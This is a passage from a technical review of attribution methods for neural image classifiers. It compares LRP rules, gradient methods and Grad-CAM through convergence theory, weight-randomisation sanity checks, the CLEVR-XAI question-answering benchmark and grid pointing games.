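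The theorem assumes an infinite sequence of matrices of bounded size whose entries converge. In the limit matrix, no column may be zero and no two columns may be orthogonal. Two columns of a non-negative matrix are orthogonal only if the corresponding neurons share no inputs. The proof tracks the largest angle between any two columns of the product, which never grows when a layer is added. If this angle did not shrink to zero, the limit matrix would have to contain a zero column or two orthogonal columns, which the assumptions rule out.

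A real network has a finite number of layers, so the theorem gives the direction of the effect but not its size. In the two-object network of the previous section, the difference between the maps for A and B shrinks fivefold with each layer. Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random non-negative matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16. After seven multiplications, the columns of the product agreed to within rounding error.

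Convolutions slow this convergence. Two neurons at opposite ends of a feature map share no inputs, which is the excluded case, so at first their relevance maps become alike only in local detail. Fully connected layers mix the whole image at once. The last layers of ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, also mix the whole image, because their feature maps measure only 7 by 7 and a few 3-by-3 convolutions span them.

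Sixt and colleagues measured convergence on 200 images in VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network. For each image, they placed two random relevance vectors at an upper layer, passed both down through the network, and computed the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 if they point the same way. The table also includes DeepLIFT, a method related to LRP that passes back differences from a reference image and lets positive and negative relevance mix.

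| Rule | Does the theorem apply? | Measured behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Positive-only | Yes | Among the fastest to converge; median similarity above 0.999999 even in the six-layer network |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | No | Converges to at least 0.99 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 5, β = 4 | No | Converges less in VGG-16, considerably in ResNet-50; noisy maps |
| LRP-0 | No | Does not converge |
| DeepLIFT | No | Does not converge, unless positive and negative relevance are kept apart |

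The theorem does not apply to the gamma rule, because that rule keeps negative shares, but the rule must behave almost the same way when γ is very large.

In convolutional layers, Sixt and colleagues compared the two vectors separately at each position of the feature map. A similarity of 1 therefore means that the relevance at each position is split across channels in the same proportions, but the amount at each position may still differ, which matters for localisation. Maps for different classes give more direct evidence. On a picture with a Persian cat and a King Charles spaniel, the positive-only maps of VGG-16 for the two animals were almost identical. Over the 200 images, Sixt and colleagues compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, using structural similarity (SSIM), a patch-by-patch comparison that gives 1 for identical images. The converging methods scored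 very close to 1 and the others between 0.4 and 0.8.

Composites only partly avoid this problem. In VGG-16, changing the target class could brighten or dim whole regions of the map, but it could not change the details within a region. That may be enough to put relevance on the right object. In ResNet-50, which has a single fully connected layer, the composite did not solve the problem.

### The reply from a 12-layer network

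Arras and colleagues disputed that these problems matter in practice. They tested attribution methods on a 12-layer network that answers questions about rendered scenes. Using the positive-only rule in every hidden layer and the box rule at the input put more relevance on the correct object than the gradient-based methods did. They suggested that rank-one convergence may become a problem only in very deep networks.

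Depth is a weak explanation, because convergence was already far along in the six-layer network. A better explanation is that the two groups varied different things. The shares in the positive-only matrices depend on the network's activations, and in the question-answering network the question enters above the convolutional layers and changes the activations there. Asking about the cyan sphere instead of the red cube therefore changes the shares, and the map can move to the sphere even if convergence is complete. Convergence means that the map would hardly change if one explained a different answer to the same question, but Arras and colleagues always explained the answer that the network gave.

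Their result shows that a converged map can still depend on the input in useful ways, and that the title *When Explanations Lie* is too sweeping for a task like theirs. The result does not show whether the positive-only rule can separate the evidence for two competing classes in the same image.

### Same function, different map

An attribution method is implementation invariant if it produces the same maps for any two networks that compute the same function. The gradient has this property because it depends only on the function. LRP-0 also has it in ReLU networks, by the equivalence above, provided that the biases' share of the relevance is not spread over the inputs. The positive-only rule lacks it, as the earlier example with two linear layers showed.

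Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, turned this into an objection about faithfulness. They built networks in which part of the image has no connection to the score, so any relevance there is certainly wrong. LRP assigned no relevance to those regions. But they also showed that such a network can be rewritten as an equivalent one in which pixels that don't influence the score receive high relevance.

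Increasing the weights on x2 in the two-layer example increases the share of relevance that the positive-only rule assigns to x2. Let h1 = ReLU(x1 + 9·x2) and h2 = ReLU(9·x2), so that the output h1 − h2 is still x1 for all non-negative pixel values. When both pixels are 1, the positive-only rule now assigns 90% of the relevance to x2, up from 50%. The gamma rule with γ = 0.25 assigns it 64%, and LRP-0 still assigns it nothing. Replacing the 9 with a sufficiently large number brings the positive-only share of x2 arbitrarily close to 100%.

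As with the watermark on the cat and dog pictures, the network does process x2 in order to cancel it, so the map can be defended as a description of the computation. That defence fails when people read the map as showing which pixels affected the score. Sarpong and Commey regard the choice between attribution methods as largely a choice of which axioms to keep, and implementation invariance is one of their axioms. This example is harder to treat as a matter of preference, because an input with no effect gets nearly all the credit. The construction shows that this can happen, but the disconnected regions stayed blank in the networks that Rao and colleagues tested as they stood. Trained networks probably contain partial cancellations of this kind, but their size can't be estimated from this example.

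### Replacing the weights with random numbers

If a map reflects what a network has learned, destroying what it has learned should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built a test on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones, starting with the output layer and working back towards the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. They also randomised individual layers while leaving the others trained. The networks were an Inception v3 trained on ImageNet and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

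As more of the network was randomised, the maps from the gradient and Grad-CAM changed, but those from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised them. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a digit as positive evidence.

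With gradient×input, the shape of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, and the rank correlation between the absolute values of the old and new maps stayed well above zero. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Adebayo and colleagues attributed the visible shape to the multiplication by the input, because a picture multiplied by random numbers still looks like the picture. Their study covered LRP only through its equivalence with gradient×input, so this finding applies to the epsilon rule, and a recognisable object in an epsilon map may owe its shape to the pixel values alone.

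Sixt and colleagues extended the test to other LRP rules. With the positive-only rule, the maps of VGG-16 kept an SSIM close to 1 even after convolutional layers were randomised. Randomising the last layer sometimes flipped the sign of the whole map, so they compared each map with both the original and its inverse and kept the higher SSIM. The LRP-0 and DeepLIFT maps changed with the new weights. The VGG-16 composite maps changed too, but mostly in how parts of the same underlying picture were scaled. Sixt and colleagues also confirmed a bug in the earlier code that had kept the guided backpropagation maps identical when early layers were randomised. The main finding still holds, because in their own runs the guided backpropagation maps did not change when the output layer was randomised.

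Later work on the test only partly agrees. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), DeepLIFT and all the methods that leave the gradient unmodified responded to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed the test as well as the plain gradient did. Its original failure may therefore be partly due to images with a single prominent object, where trained and random networks respond to the same edges.

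### The objection to randomising from the top

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, made the most detailed case against ranking methods by this test. Several of them had also written the original LRP paper. They started from two conflicting measurements on ImageNet. Blurring the 30 most relevant patches of each image lowered the model's score much more when the patches were chosen using guided backpropagation or several LRP variants than when they were chosen using the gradient, gradient×input or integrated gradients. In the randomisation test, however, guided backpropagation and LRP did worse than those methods.

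Part of their explanation is that the test rewards noise. One factor in SSIM is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Two unrelated noise maps have a covariance of about zero, which makes the factor tiny. A method that ignored the network and drew fresh random numbers every time would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, so their good results may owe little to faithfulness.

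Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same, for three reasons:

- If the untouched lower layers don't respond to a pixel, no set of weights above them can make the score depend on it. In their VGG-16 examples, lakes and grass had little relevance both before and after randomisation.
- Shortcut connections carry information past the randomised layer. When they randomised one late convolution in a ResNet-34, the scores of the 1,000 classes still correlated clearly with the old ones. LRP showed the part of the map that came through the shortcut almost unchanged and the part that came through the random weights strongly changed.
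- Large activations tend to dominate whatever the weights above them are. Take two equally large groups of neurons, one with activations at least five times as strong as the other. By their theorem, the weaker group has at most about a 6% chance of making the larger contribution to a randomly weighted, active neuron.

The last point depends on numbers. If a hundred weak neurons compete with a single strong one, the same formula gives up to 35%.

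Binder and colleagues conclude that the weight-randomisation test can show whether a map responds to the weights at all, but cannot rank the methods that pass. Their argument is persuasive, and it removes one reason for preferring the gradient to LRP. It is a weaker defence of the positive-only rule. Sixt and colleagues kept the image and the weights fixed when they compared that rule's maps for two classes, so neither shortcuts nor surviving activations explain why the maps were the same. Their comparison supports only limited conclusions about LRP-0, because noise alone could make its maps for two classes differ.

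The conflict with the blurring results may also be smaller than it looks. Most ImageNet pictures have one main object. A map that always highlights this object, whatever the target class, would do well on a test that blurs its highest-ranked patches, but it would not distinguish between two classes.

### Alignment with the input

The most recent theory attributes these effects to how ReLU neurons select their inputs. A neuron without a bias fires only if its weight vector points roughly the same way as its input, so a sum of the firing neurons' weight vectors with positive coefficients tends to point towards the input too. The ordinary gradient uses coefficients of both signs, which cancels much of this tendency. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) proved in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* that for a wide hidden layer of random weights with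 no preferred direction, guided backpropagation and the positive-only rule approximately return the image itself. Replacing the weights with new random ones preserves this tendency, so the map hardly changes.

Zheng and colleagues extend their analysis to several layers by assuming that the weight vectors in a layer have equal length and are at right angles to one another. Random weights come close to meeting this assumption, and closer than trained weights do. In VGG-16, the maps did grow more similar to the image as the modified rules were applied to more layers, and the effect was stronger with random weights than with trained ones. With trained weights, the maps lost background such as leaves and branches but kept the edges of a bird. Zheng and colleagues conclude that such maps show which information from the image the network uses, rather than a score for each pixel. Maps read this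 way could be useful for some purposes, but this reading drops the claim that their values measure support for the target class.

To test their account against its rivals, Zheng and colleagues also started the backward pass from only the strongest 10% or only the weakest 10% of a layer's activations. The two maps differed when the pass started from lower layers, but not when it started from higher ones. They take this as evidence against the role that Binder and colleagues assign to large activations. The result also fits rank-one convergence, under which the starting pattern has little effect on the map.

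In another experiment, they deleted most of the weights in the top layers instead of randomising them, and the maps lost much of their content. They present this as a failure of the rank-one theory, which they take to predict that no change in the top layers can affect the map. But Sixt and colleagues' theorem excludes zero columns and neurons with no shared inputs, and deleting most connections can produce both. Convolutions also converge only locally, so cutting connections in higher layers can still shift relevance from one region to another.

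## Rendered scenes with a question about one object

Arras and colleagues based their reply to the convergence argument on CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark of computer-rendered scenes in which a question determines where relevance should fall. They released it in 2020, and *Information Fusion* published it in 2022. The positive-only rule did very well on the benchmark, while the epsilon rule did very badly.

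The scenes come from the generator of CLEVR, an older dataset for testing whether networks can reason about pictures. Each scene shows 3 to 10 cubes, spheres and cylinders placed at random on a grey surface. They come in eight colours, two sizes and two materials, and often partly hide one another. Arras and colleagues generated 10,000 new scenes and two sets of questions. Each of the 39,761 simple questions is about one attribute of one object, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The 100,000 complex questions also involve comparisons, counting and spatial relations.

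### Why a question makes the test selective

An ordinary image classifier detects the same features whichever class one later explains, and only its final layer weights them differently for "cat" and "dog". Arras and colleagues are therefore not surprised that maps for different classes look alike. They suspect that class-discriminative maps are too much to expect from a network trained on pictures with one labelled object each.

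The question changes how the network processes the image, so a faithful map must change when the question is about a different object. A method that always highlights the most striking object, or the centre of the picture, will do badly. Each scene contains 6.5 objects on average, and the target covers only 2.6% of the image. The scenes are also unaltered and similar to the network's training images, so there are no covered patches to distort its output.

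The network is a Relation Network with 12 layers. Four convolutional layers reduce the 128-by-128-pixel image to a 7-by-7 grid of positions, while a recurrent network turns the question into a vector. For every pair of grid positions, the network joins their features to the question vector and passes them through four fully connected layers. It adds up the results for all pairs, and three more fully connected layers map the sum to one of 28 answers. The network answers 98.2% of the simple questions correctly.

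Arras and colleagues made the masks by rendering each scene a second time without lights, with every object in its own flat colour. Each question comes with a short program that computes the answer from a list of the objects, and running it identifies the target. The single-object mask contains the target's pixels. A looser mask contains all objects and leaves out only the grey surroundings.

Arras and colleagues scored only correctly answered questions, because a wrong answer may come from the wrong object. They also show two wrong answers. In one scene, the question asked for the colour of a rubber ball, which was yellow, and the network answered "brown". No method put any relevance on the ball, and Arras and colleagues concluded from the maps that the network had based its answer on a small brown cylinder instead. In the other scene, the network answered "brown" for a small red object.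 LRP placed 88% of its relevance on that object, so the network had apparently found the right object but got its colour wrong. They chose these examples by the network's confidence, not by how the maps looked. Two cases are weak evidence, but a method that simply highlighted whatever the question described would have marked the yellow ball.

### Scores for a single target

The table gives average scores for the simple questions. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image. The last column divides the first mass accuracy by the second, which gives roughly the share of relevance on objects that went to the correct object.

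| Method | Mass accuracy, target | Rank accuracy, target | Mass accuracy, all objects | Target's share of relevance on objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP (positive-only, box rule at the input) | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 89% |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 89% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 73% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 82% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 81% |
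| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 74% |
| Gradient×input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 77% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 28% |
| Evenly spread map | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 16% |

Arras and colleagues treat the all-objects mask as a weak sanity check, because the grey surface carries no information about the answer. The mask also helps explain how the methods rank. Integrated gradients puts as little relevance on the background as LRP does, but it puts about a quarter of its relevance on the wrong objects. LRP and Excitation Backprop identify the target equally well. They differ only in the input layer, where LRP's box rule reduces the relevance on the background from 10% to 4%.

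Grad-CAM fails in this network because its map is coarse and because it averages the gradient of each feature map over all positions. The map has only 49 values, each of which covers about 330 pixels after enlargement, while a small target has 189 pixels on average. The averaging gives a feature map that responds to spheres the same weight at every sphere, although the question is about only one of them. Arras and colleagues similarly say that the averaging dilutes the gradient.

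Target size affects the other methods too. Keeping only targets of more than 1,000 pixels raised the mass accuracy of the gradient from 0.49 to 0.82 and that of LRP from 0.85 to 0.91. This shrinks LRP's lead from 0.36 to 0.09, so much of the lead comes from small or partly hidden objects. The network's confidence had a weaker effect. LRP scored 0.90 on answers with a probability above 0.99999. When the network is less confident, it may be using several objects, in which case a faithful map would score below 1.

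Nearly all the mass accuracies use squared relevance, so they look better than the maps do. Suppose 400 target pixels have a relevance of 1 each and 1,600 other pixels have 0.2 each. The target then holds 56% of the relevance but 86% of the squared relevance. Rank accuracy does not have this problem, and LRP's rank accuracy of 0.72 is still well above the 0.53 for integrated gradients.

### The check with colour questions

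All these scores rely on the assumption that the network gets the answer from the target, but it might be able to answer some questions from other parts of the image. For example, an object's shadow reveals its shape, and the masks exclude shadows. Questions about colour avoid this problem because only the object itself shows its colour.

Arras and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure with colour questions alone. LRP scored 0.87 for mass and 0.73 for rank, and integrated gradients scored 0.70 and 0.54. On all simple questions, LRP had scored 0.85 and 0.72. They conclude that the network concentrates on the target whatever the question. This reasoning is a little circular for the other question types, since it relies on the maps under test, but for colour questions the network's accuracy is independent evidence. The generator assigns colours at random, so a network that gets nearly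 all of them right must be using the target's pixels. The ranking hardly changes on these questions, which is good evidence that shadows do not explain it.

### Which LRP rules did best

Arras and colleagues tried several LRP configurations:

| Configuration | Result |
|---|---|
| Positive-only in all hidden layers, box rule at the input | Best: 0.85 mass, 0.72 rank |
| Epsilon in the last three layers, positive-only below, box rule at the input | On par or slightly worse |
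| Positive-only in every layer, including the input | 0.80 mass, 0.69 rank |
| Epsilon in all fully connected layers, positive-only in the convolutions | Consistently worse |
| Epsilon in every layer | Very poor |

They give no figure for the last row. Their ε was only 0.001, however, so that method should give nearly the same map as gradient×input, whose best version reached 0.43 and 0.31.

The order of the rows fits the structure of the network. The last three layers come after the sum over all pairs, where the network holds 256 numbers with no image positions attached. A rule applied there can shift relevance between features but cannot directly assign it to a place in the image, which is probably why the epsilon rule did little harm. The network uses the question to select an object in the four fully connected layers before the sum, and using the epsilon rule there too made the maps worse.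 In the convolutional layers below, each grid position depends on a window of only 31 by 31 pixels. Relevance that reaches the right position therefore lands near the right object, even if the positive-only rule blurs it completely within the window. This is another reason why convergence need not hurt localisation in this network.

Merging batch normalisation into neighbouring layers did not improve the scores. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022) also included this benchmark in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*. They found that merging generally helped across their networks, though the benefit depended on the measure.

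### Why the epsilon rule failed

The epsilon rule had worked well in networks for text and other sequences. Arras and colleagues suggest that it failed here because of the nature and spatial structure of image networks. That explanation is too general to test easily, but their results point to a more specific cause, the grey background.

Gradient×input multiplies a noisy gradient by the pixel value. On a black background the noise disappears, because the pixel value is zero. The CLEVR background is grey and covers about 84% of the image, so the noise remains. Arras and colleagues say that shifting the pixel values to an average of zero would probably have helped gradient×input. By a rough estimate from the table, if the relevance on the background vanished and the rest stayed the same, the mass accuracy of gradient×input would rise from 0.43 to about 0.77, which is the target's share of the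 relevance on objects. Excitation Backprop would rise from 0.80 to 0.89, so the gap would fall from 0.37 to 0.12.

Integrated gradients provides a more direct test because it multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the image and a baseline. With a black baseline, it scored 0.27 for both mass and rank. With a baseline of the average colour, which makes the difference small on the grey surface, it scored 0.71 for mass and 0.53 for rank. Changing the baseline also changes the images over which the method averages the gradient, so some of the gain may not come from the background.

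The grey background reveals noise that was already in the gradient. The plain gradient, which is not multiplied by pixel values, scored only 0.49. Shifting the pixel values would hide the noise on the surface but leave the gradient just as noisy, and it would also take relevance away from grey objects that should receive it.

### Questions about several objects

A complex question can depend on several objects, and there is no single correct way to choose them. Arras and colleagues therefore built masks of increasing size from the question's program. One example question picks out a small brown sphere from among the shiny objects and then looks for other objects of the same size, shiny or not. The smallest mask, "unique", contains only objects that the program has to identify individually, which in this example is the sphere. The next mask adds the last non-empty set of objects that the program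 produced, which is all the other small objects. The "union" mask contains every set the program produced, so it also includes a large shiny cylinder. The largest mask again contains all objects.

| | Unique | Unique and last set | Union | All objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of objects | 2.0 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 6.5 |
| LRP, mass accuracy | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| LRP, rank accuracy | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
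| Integrated gradients, mass accuracy | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Integrated gradients, rank accuracy | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Grad-CAM, mass accuracy | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.34 |

The ranking is much the same as for simple questions, and LRP's lead is largest on the most selective masks. But Arras and colleagues excluded all counting questions, about a third of the total, because the network was less accurate on them (between 72.2% and 93.0%, depending on the question type). This omission matters because counting is the clearest case of an answer that depends on several objects at once. The study also excluded questions about whether something exists when the answer was no, since no object matches.

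Mass accuracy also doesn't measure how a map divides relevance among the relevant objects. If a question depends on a sphere and a cube, a map with all its relevance on the sphere scores a perfect 1. Such a map would usually score below 1 on rank accuracy, because the cube's pixels would not be among those with the highest relevance. LRP's rank accuracy is lower on complex questions, 0.64 instead of 0.72. This may be partly because its maps place little relevance on some of the relevant objects, but the averages are not enough to tell.

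Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, used a score that does penalise omissions. The score is the area shared by the highlighted region and the mask, divided by the total area they cover. Their images contain a letter and up to two white boxes on black, and they controlled which objects determined the label. In one setting, the label was 1 only if both boxes were present. They checked the network's behaviour on images that differed in a single object. Ten leading attribution methods did reasonably well on average when one object decided the label. When several objects mattered together, none reached an average score of 0.5, which Kim and colleagues consider a lenient standard. Maps of networks with different decision rules also became hard to tell apart by eye. Good scores on questions about one object may therefore be weak evidence that a method works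 for decisions that combine several.

### How far to trust the ranking

Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings, such as the pooling, using the same simple questions on which they report scores. With almost 40,000 questions, chance has little influence on this choice, but users without a mask cannot choose settings this way. SmoothGrad would have scored at least 0.10 lower in mass accuracy with the settings its inventors recommend, and integrated gradients would have fallen below gradient×input with the black baseline its inventors used. LRP is just as sensitive to its settings. Captum, a library of attribution methods, applies the epsilon rule by default to every type of layer that needs a rule, so a user who changes nothing gets the LRP configuration that did worst on CLEVR-XAI.

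The benchmark also comes from people with a stake in the result. Samek is one of the inventors of LRP, and in an announcement by BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, he said the team was "extremely happy" that LRP was among the best methods. This is a reason for caution, although the data and code are public and one LRP rule did badly while another did well. A bigger limitation is that the network is small, with four convolutional layers of 24 filters each, so the ranking may not hold in the far larger networks that answer questions about images today.

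### Later tests in which the epsilon rule did better

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques*, object that CLEVR-XAI checks where relevance lies but not how much each object should get. Their own images show simple shapes on three kinds of background: black and white lines, a single wood texture, and 5,640 different textures. The ground truth specifies each shape's importance as well as its location. They trained a convolutional network on each version until it was nearly perfect, then compared 13 methods on two measures. One is the work needed to move the relevance in the map to match the ground truth (0 is perfect), and the other is their overlap (1 is perfect).

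LRP came first or second on both measures for every background. Its overlap was 0.099, 0.094 and 0.202 on the three versions, against 0.077, 0.073 and 0.144 for integrated gradients. Guided backpropagation was the strongest of the other methods and beat LRP on both measures with the varied textures. These overlaps are low even for the best methods, partly because the measure compares single pixels, so a map that marks only the edges of a shape loses points.

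Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used default settings throughout, with code from the methods' inventors or from Captum, so "LRP" in their study very probably means the epsilon rule in every layer. Their results show that this rule can beat the gradient, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM on simple shapes, which looks like a reversal of the CLEVR-XAI result. However, they tested no other LRP rule, so the study cannot show that the epsilon rule beats the positive-only rule.

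*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, by the climate researchers Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), compares attribution methods directly. Its images are 65 by 65 pixels and contain outlined circles and squares with the value 1 on a background of 0. A small convolutional network decides which of the two shapes covers more pixels, and after 450,000 training images it is right more than 99% of the time. The ground truth has a sign, so if the answer is "squares", pixels in squares count for it and pixels in circles count against it.

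On example images, maps from LRP-0 (the epsilon rule with ε = 0) had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.6 with the ground truth, while maps from the positive-only rule reached only 0.1 to 0.2. Using LRP-0 in the three fully connected layers and the positive-only rule in the convolutional layers gave 0.8 to 0.9. Mamalakis and colleagues report the same ranking across many images but do not give the figures.

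The missing sign is enough to explain the positive-only rule's bad result. One example has 270 square pixels and 180 circle pixels. A map that gave the same positive value to these 450 pixels and zero to the rest would have a correlation of 0.19 with the ground truth. In the other example, which has 255 square pixels and 342 circle pixels, the correlation would be 0.14. So the positive-only rule may have found the shapes almost perfectly. Such a map would get a perfect score under the CLEVR-XAI scoring, which ignores signs, if the mask covered all the shapes.

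The black background also improved the epsilon rule's results. Mamalakis and colleagues showed this by subtracting 1 from every pixel and adjusting the first layer to keep the network's predictions the same. The shapes then had the value 0 and the background −1. Gradient×input and every LRP variant without a special input rule now gave no relevance to the body of the shapes and marked only their surroundings. The maps from the composite with the flat rule at the input did not change. The box rule's maps would not change either, because the rule uses only each pixel's distance from the lowest and highest possible values, which the shift preserves.

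Depth probably also matters. The network for circles and squares has fewer than ten layers, so its gradient is not very noisy. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, 2026) reports that in the deeper VGG-16, a tiny disturbance of the image changed the LRP-0 map by 1.5% and the maps of other rules by at most 0.11%.

The epsilon rule has also done well on data other than images. In an earlier benchmark from the same climate group, *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (2021), LRP-0 was among the best methods for a fully connected network trained on a sum of simple functions. In *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026), the epsilon and gamma rules put about 93% to 98% of the relevance on the correct nodes of artificial graphs with a clear structure,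 more than the alpha-beta and positive-only rules did. Both results are consistent with the view of Arras and colleagues that the epsilon rule suits other kinds of data. The task with circles and squares shows that the epsilon rule can also beat the positive-only rule on images if the background is zero and the signs matter.

| Test | Background | Do signs count? | Epsilon everywhere | Positive-only | Epsilon or LRP-0 in the last three layers only |
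|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arras and colleagues | Grey | No | Very poor | Best, with the box rule at the input | On par or slightly worse |
| Miró-Nicolau and colleagues | Textures | No | First or second of 13 methods | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mamalakis and colleagues | Zero | Yes | Middling | Worst | Best |

Only the composite configuration did well in both tests that compared rules. In the network for circles and squares, the fully connected layers still receive a separate input from each position. LRP-0 can therefore give positive relevance to the positions of the squares and negative relevance to those of the circles. The positive-only rule then carries these values down to the pixels without changing their sign or adding the noise of the gradient.

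## Grids of images with known classes

Unlike CLEVR-XAI, which needs rendered scenes and a network built for one task, grid tests work with ordinary photographs and ImageNet classifiers. They put several photographs of different classes side by side and check whether the map for each class highlights the right photograph. The mask is the whole photograph, so nobody has to outline objects, but relevance on the background, such as the pasture behind a horse, also counts as correct.

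Moritz Böhle, Mario Fritz and Bernt Schiele introduced the standard version, the grid pointing game, in 2021. It usually has four photographs in a 2×2 grid. The convolutional layers process the whole grid, the classification layers run at every position of the resulting feature map, and an average over the positions gives one score per class. An attribution method then produces a map for each of the four classes, and each map gets the score

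L = positive relevance in the target class's cell / positive relevance in the whole grid

This is mass accuracy with negative relevance set to zero. A perfect map scores 1 and an evenly spread one 0.25.

Always highlighting the most striking photograph does not improve a method's average score. If a method returned the same map for all four classes, its four scores would be that map's shares in the four cells, which add up to 1, so the average would be exactly 0.25. The game therefore directly tests the claim by Sixt and colleagues that positive-only maps barely depend on the target class.

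Only positive relevance counts, so a map with equal amounts of positive and negative specks everywhere also scores 0.25, even if the specks cancel out in the three wrong cells. A map with no positive relevance has no defined score. Rao and colleagues count it as 0, while *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) leaves it out of the average, which gives methods that produce such maps a higher average score.

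### Mosaics with two target photographs

Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021), in *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, used a slightly different grid, which they call a mosaic. It has four photographs in random positions, two of the target class and two of other classes. Their score, Focus, is the share of positive relevance that falls on the two target photographs, so chance is 0.5. They prefer mosaics to covering or blurring parts of an image because only the borders between the photographs look unlike the training data. As a check, they computed Grad-CAM maps for a VGG16 network, and the average Focus was 0.94 with trained weights and 0.49 with random weights.

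Their LRP composite used the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers, the positive-only rule in the convolutions and the box rule at the input. The table gives its average Focus, then Grad-CAM's.

| Dataset | AlexNet | VGG16 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 0.92 / 0.91 | 0.95 / 0.94 | 0.97 / 0.97 |
| Museum artworks, by medium | 0.72 / 0.83 | 0.78 / 0.86 | 0.89 / 0.89 |
| Indoor scenes | 0.69 / 0.81 | 0.60 / 0.82 | 0.92 / 0.92 |
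| ImageNet | 0.73 / 0.79 | 0.79 / 0.84 | 0.88 / 0.88 |

Integrated gradients scored between 0.50 and 0.69 and SmoothGrad between 0.50 and 0.58, so both were often no better than chance. Arias-Duart and colleagues conclude that LRP may be the best method for very accurate networks but is less reliable for weaker ones.

Accuracy doesn't fully explain the scores, though. VGG16 recognised 69% of the indoor scenes and AlexNet 36% of the ImageNet pictures, yet LRP did worse on the indoor scenes (0.60 against 0.73). The type of network seems to matter more. On ResNet-18, LRP and Grad-CAM differ by less than 0.01 on every dataset, and the network's structure suggests why. Its last convolutional layer is followed only by an average over positions and one fully connected layer. If a_cp is the activation of channel *c* at position *p*, and w_c is that channel's weight for the target class, the epsilon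 rule gives position *p* a net relevance proportional to Σ w_c·a_cp. Grad-CAM computes the same sum before it drops negative values, so both methods start from the same coarse map. Grad-CAM then enlarges the map, while LRP passes it down to the pixels with the positive-only rule. AlexNet and VGG16 have three fully connected layers at the top, where the two methods can diverge.

### Cutting the connections between cells

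In an ordinary grid, all four photographs can influence every class score, so relevance in the wrong cell is not certain to be a mistake. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, therefore added two versions in which they control what can influence a score:

- In the fully disconnected grid, each photograph passes through the convolutional layers alone and has its own copy of the classification layers. The other three photographs have no connection to its class score, so any relevance on them is wrong.
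- In the partly disconnected grid, the convolutional layers process the whole grid, but each class score uses only the feature-map positions above its own photograph. Neighbouring photographs can still leak in near the borders, where the windows of the convolutions overlap them.

A connection with zero weight carries no signal. Covering a photograph would not give the same guarantee, because the shape and position of the cover can still affect the network's output.

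The 2022 study tested VGG11 and ResNet18 and did not include LRP. The extended version added LRP and five deeper or more accurate networks, including VGG19 and ResNet152. Rao and colleagues computed 2,000 maps for each method and type of grid, using 500 ordinary grids with four target classes each and 1,000 grids of each disconnected type with two target classes each. They used only photographs that the network had classified with a probability of at least 0.99.

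In the disconnected grids, the top-left and bottom-right photographs show the same class, for example two butterflies, but the score under test depends on only one of them. Grad-CAM marks both because it averages its weights over all positions. The same averaging kept it from singling out one sphere among several in CLEVR-XAI. Layer-CAM, a variant that skips the averaging, marks only the photograph that affects the score.

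RISE also put relevance on disconnected photographs, while occlusion was nearly perfect. RISE hides random parts of the image many times and assigns each pixel the average score of the trials in which that pixel was visible. A useless pixel therefore gains relevance whenever it happens to be visible with useful ones.

LRP, gradient×input and integrated gradients were also nearly perfect, but the test is easy for them because their backward passes multiply by each connection's weight, so no relevance crosses a connection with weight zero. Rao and colleagues call a good result here necessary but not sufficient, since the test does not measure where relevance goes within the target photograph. It also cannot be used to rank LRP rules, because they all pass. Results on the partly disconnected grid were similar, though a little relevance crossed the borders.

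### Comparing methods at the same layer

On ordinary grids, pixel-level maps from gradient×input and integrated gradients scored close to chance, while Grad-CAM did well. Rao and colleagues argue that this comparison is unfair because Grad-CAM normally explains only the few layers after the last convolution, whereas the other two explain the whole network. To make it fair, they treated everything up to a chosen layer as fixed preprocessing and had every method explain the rest. They repeated this for the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer.

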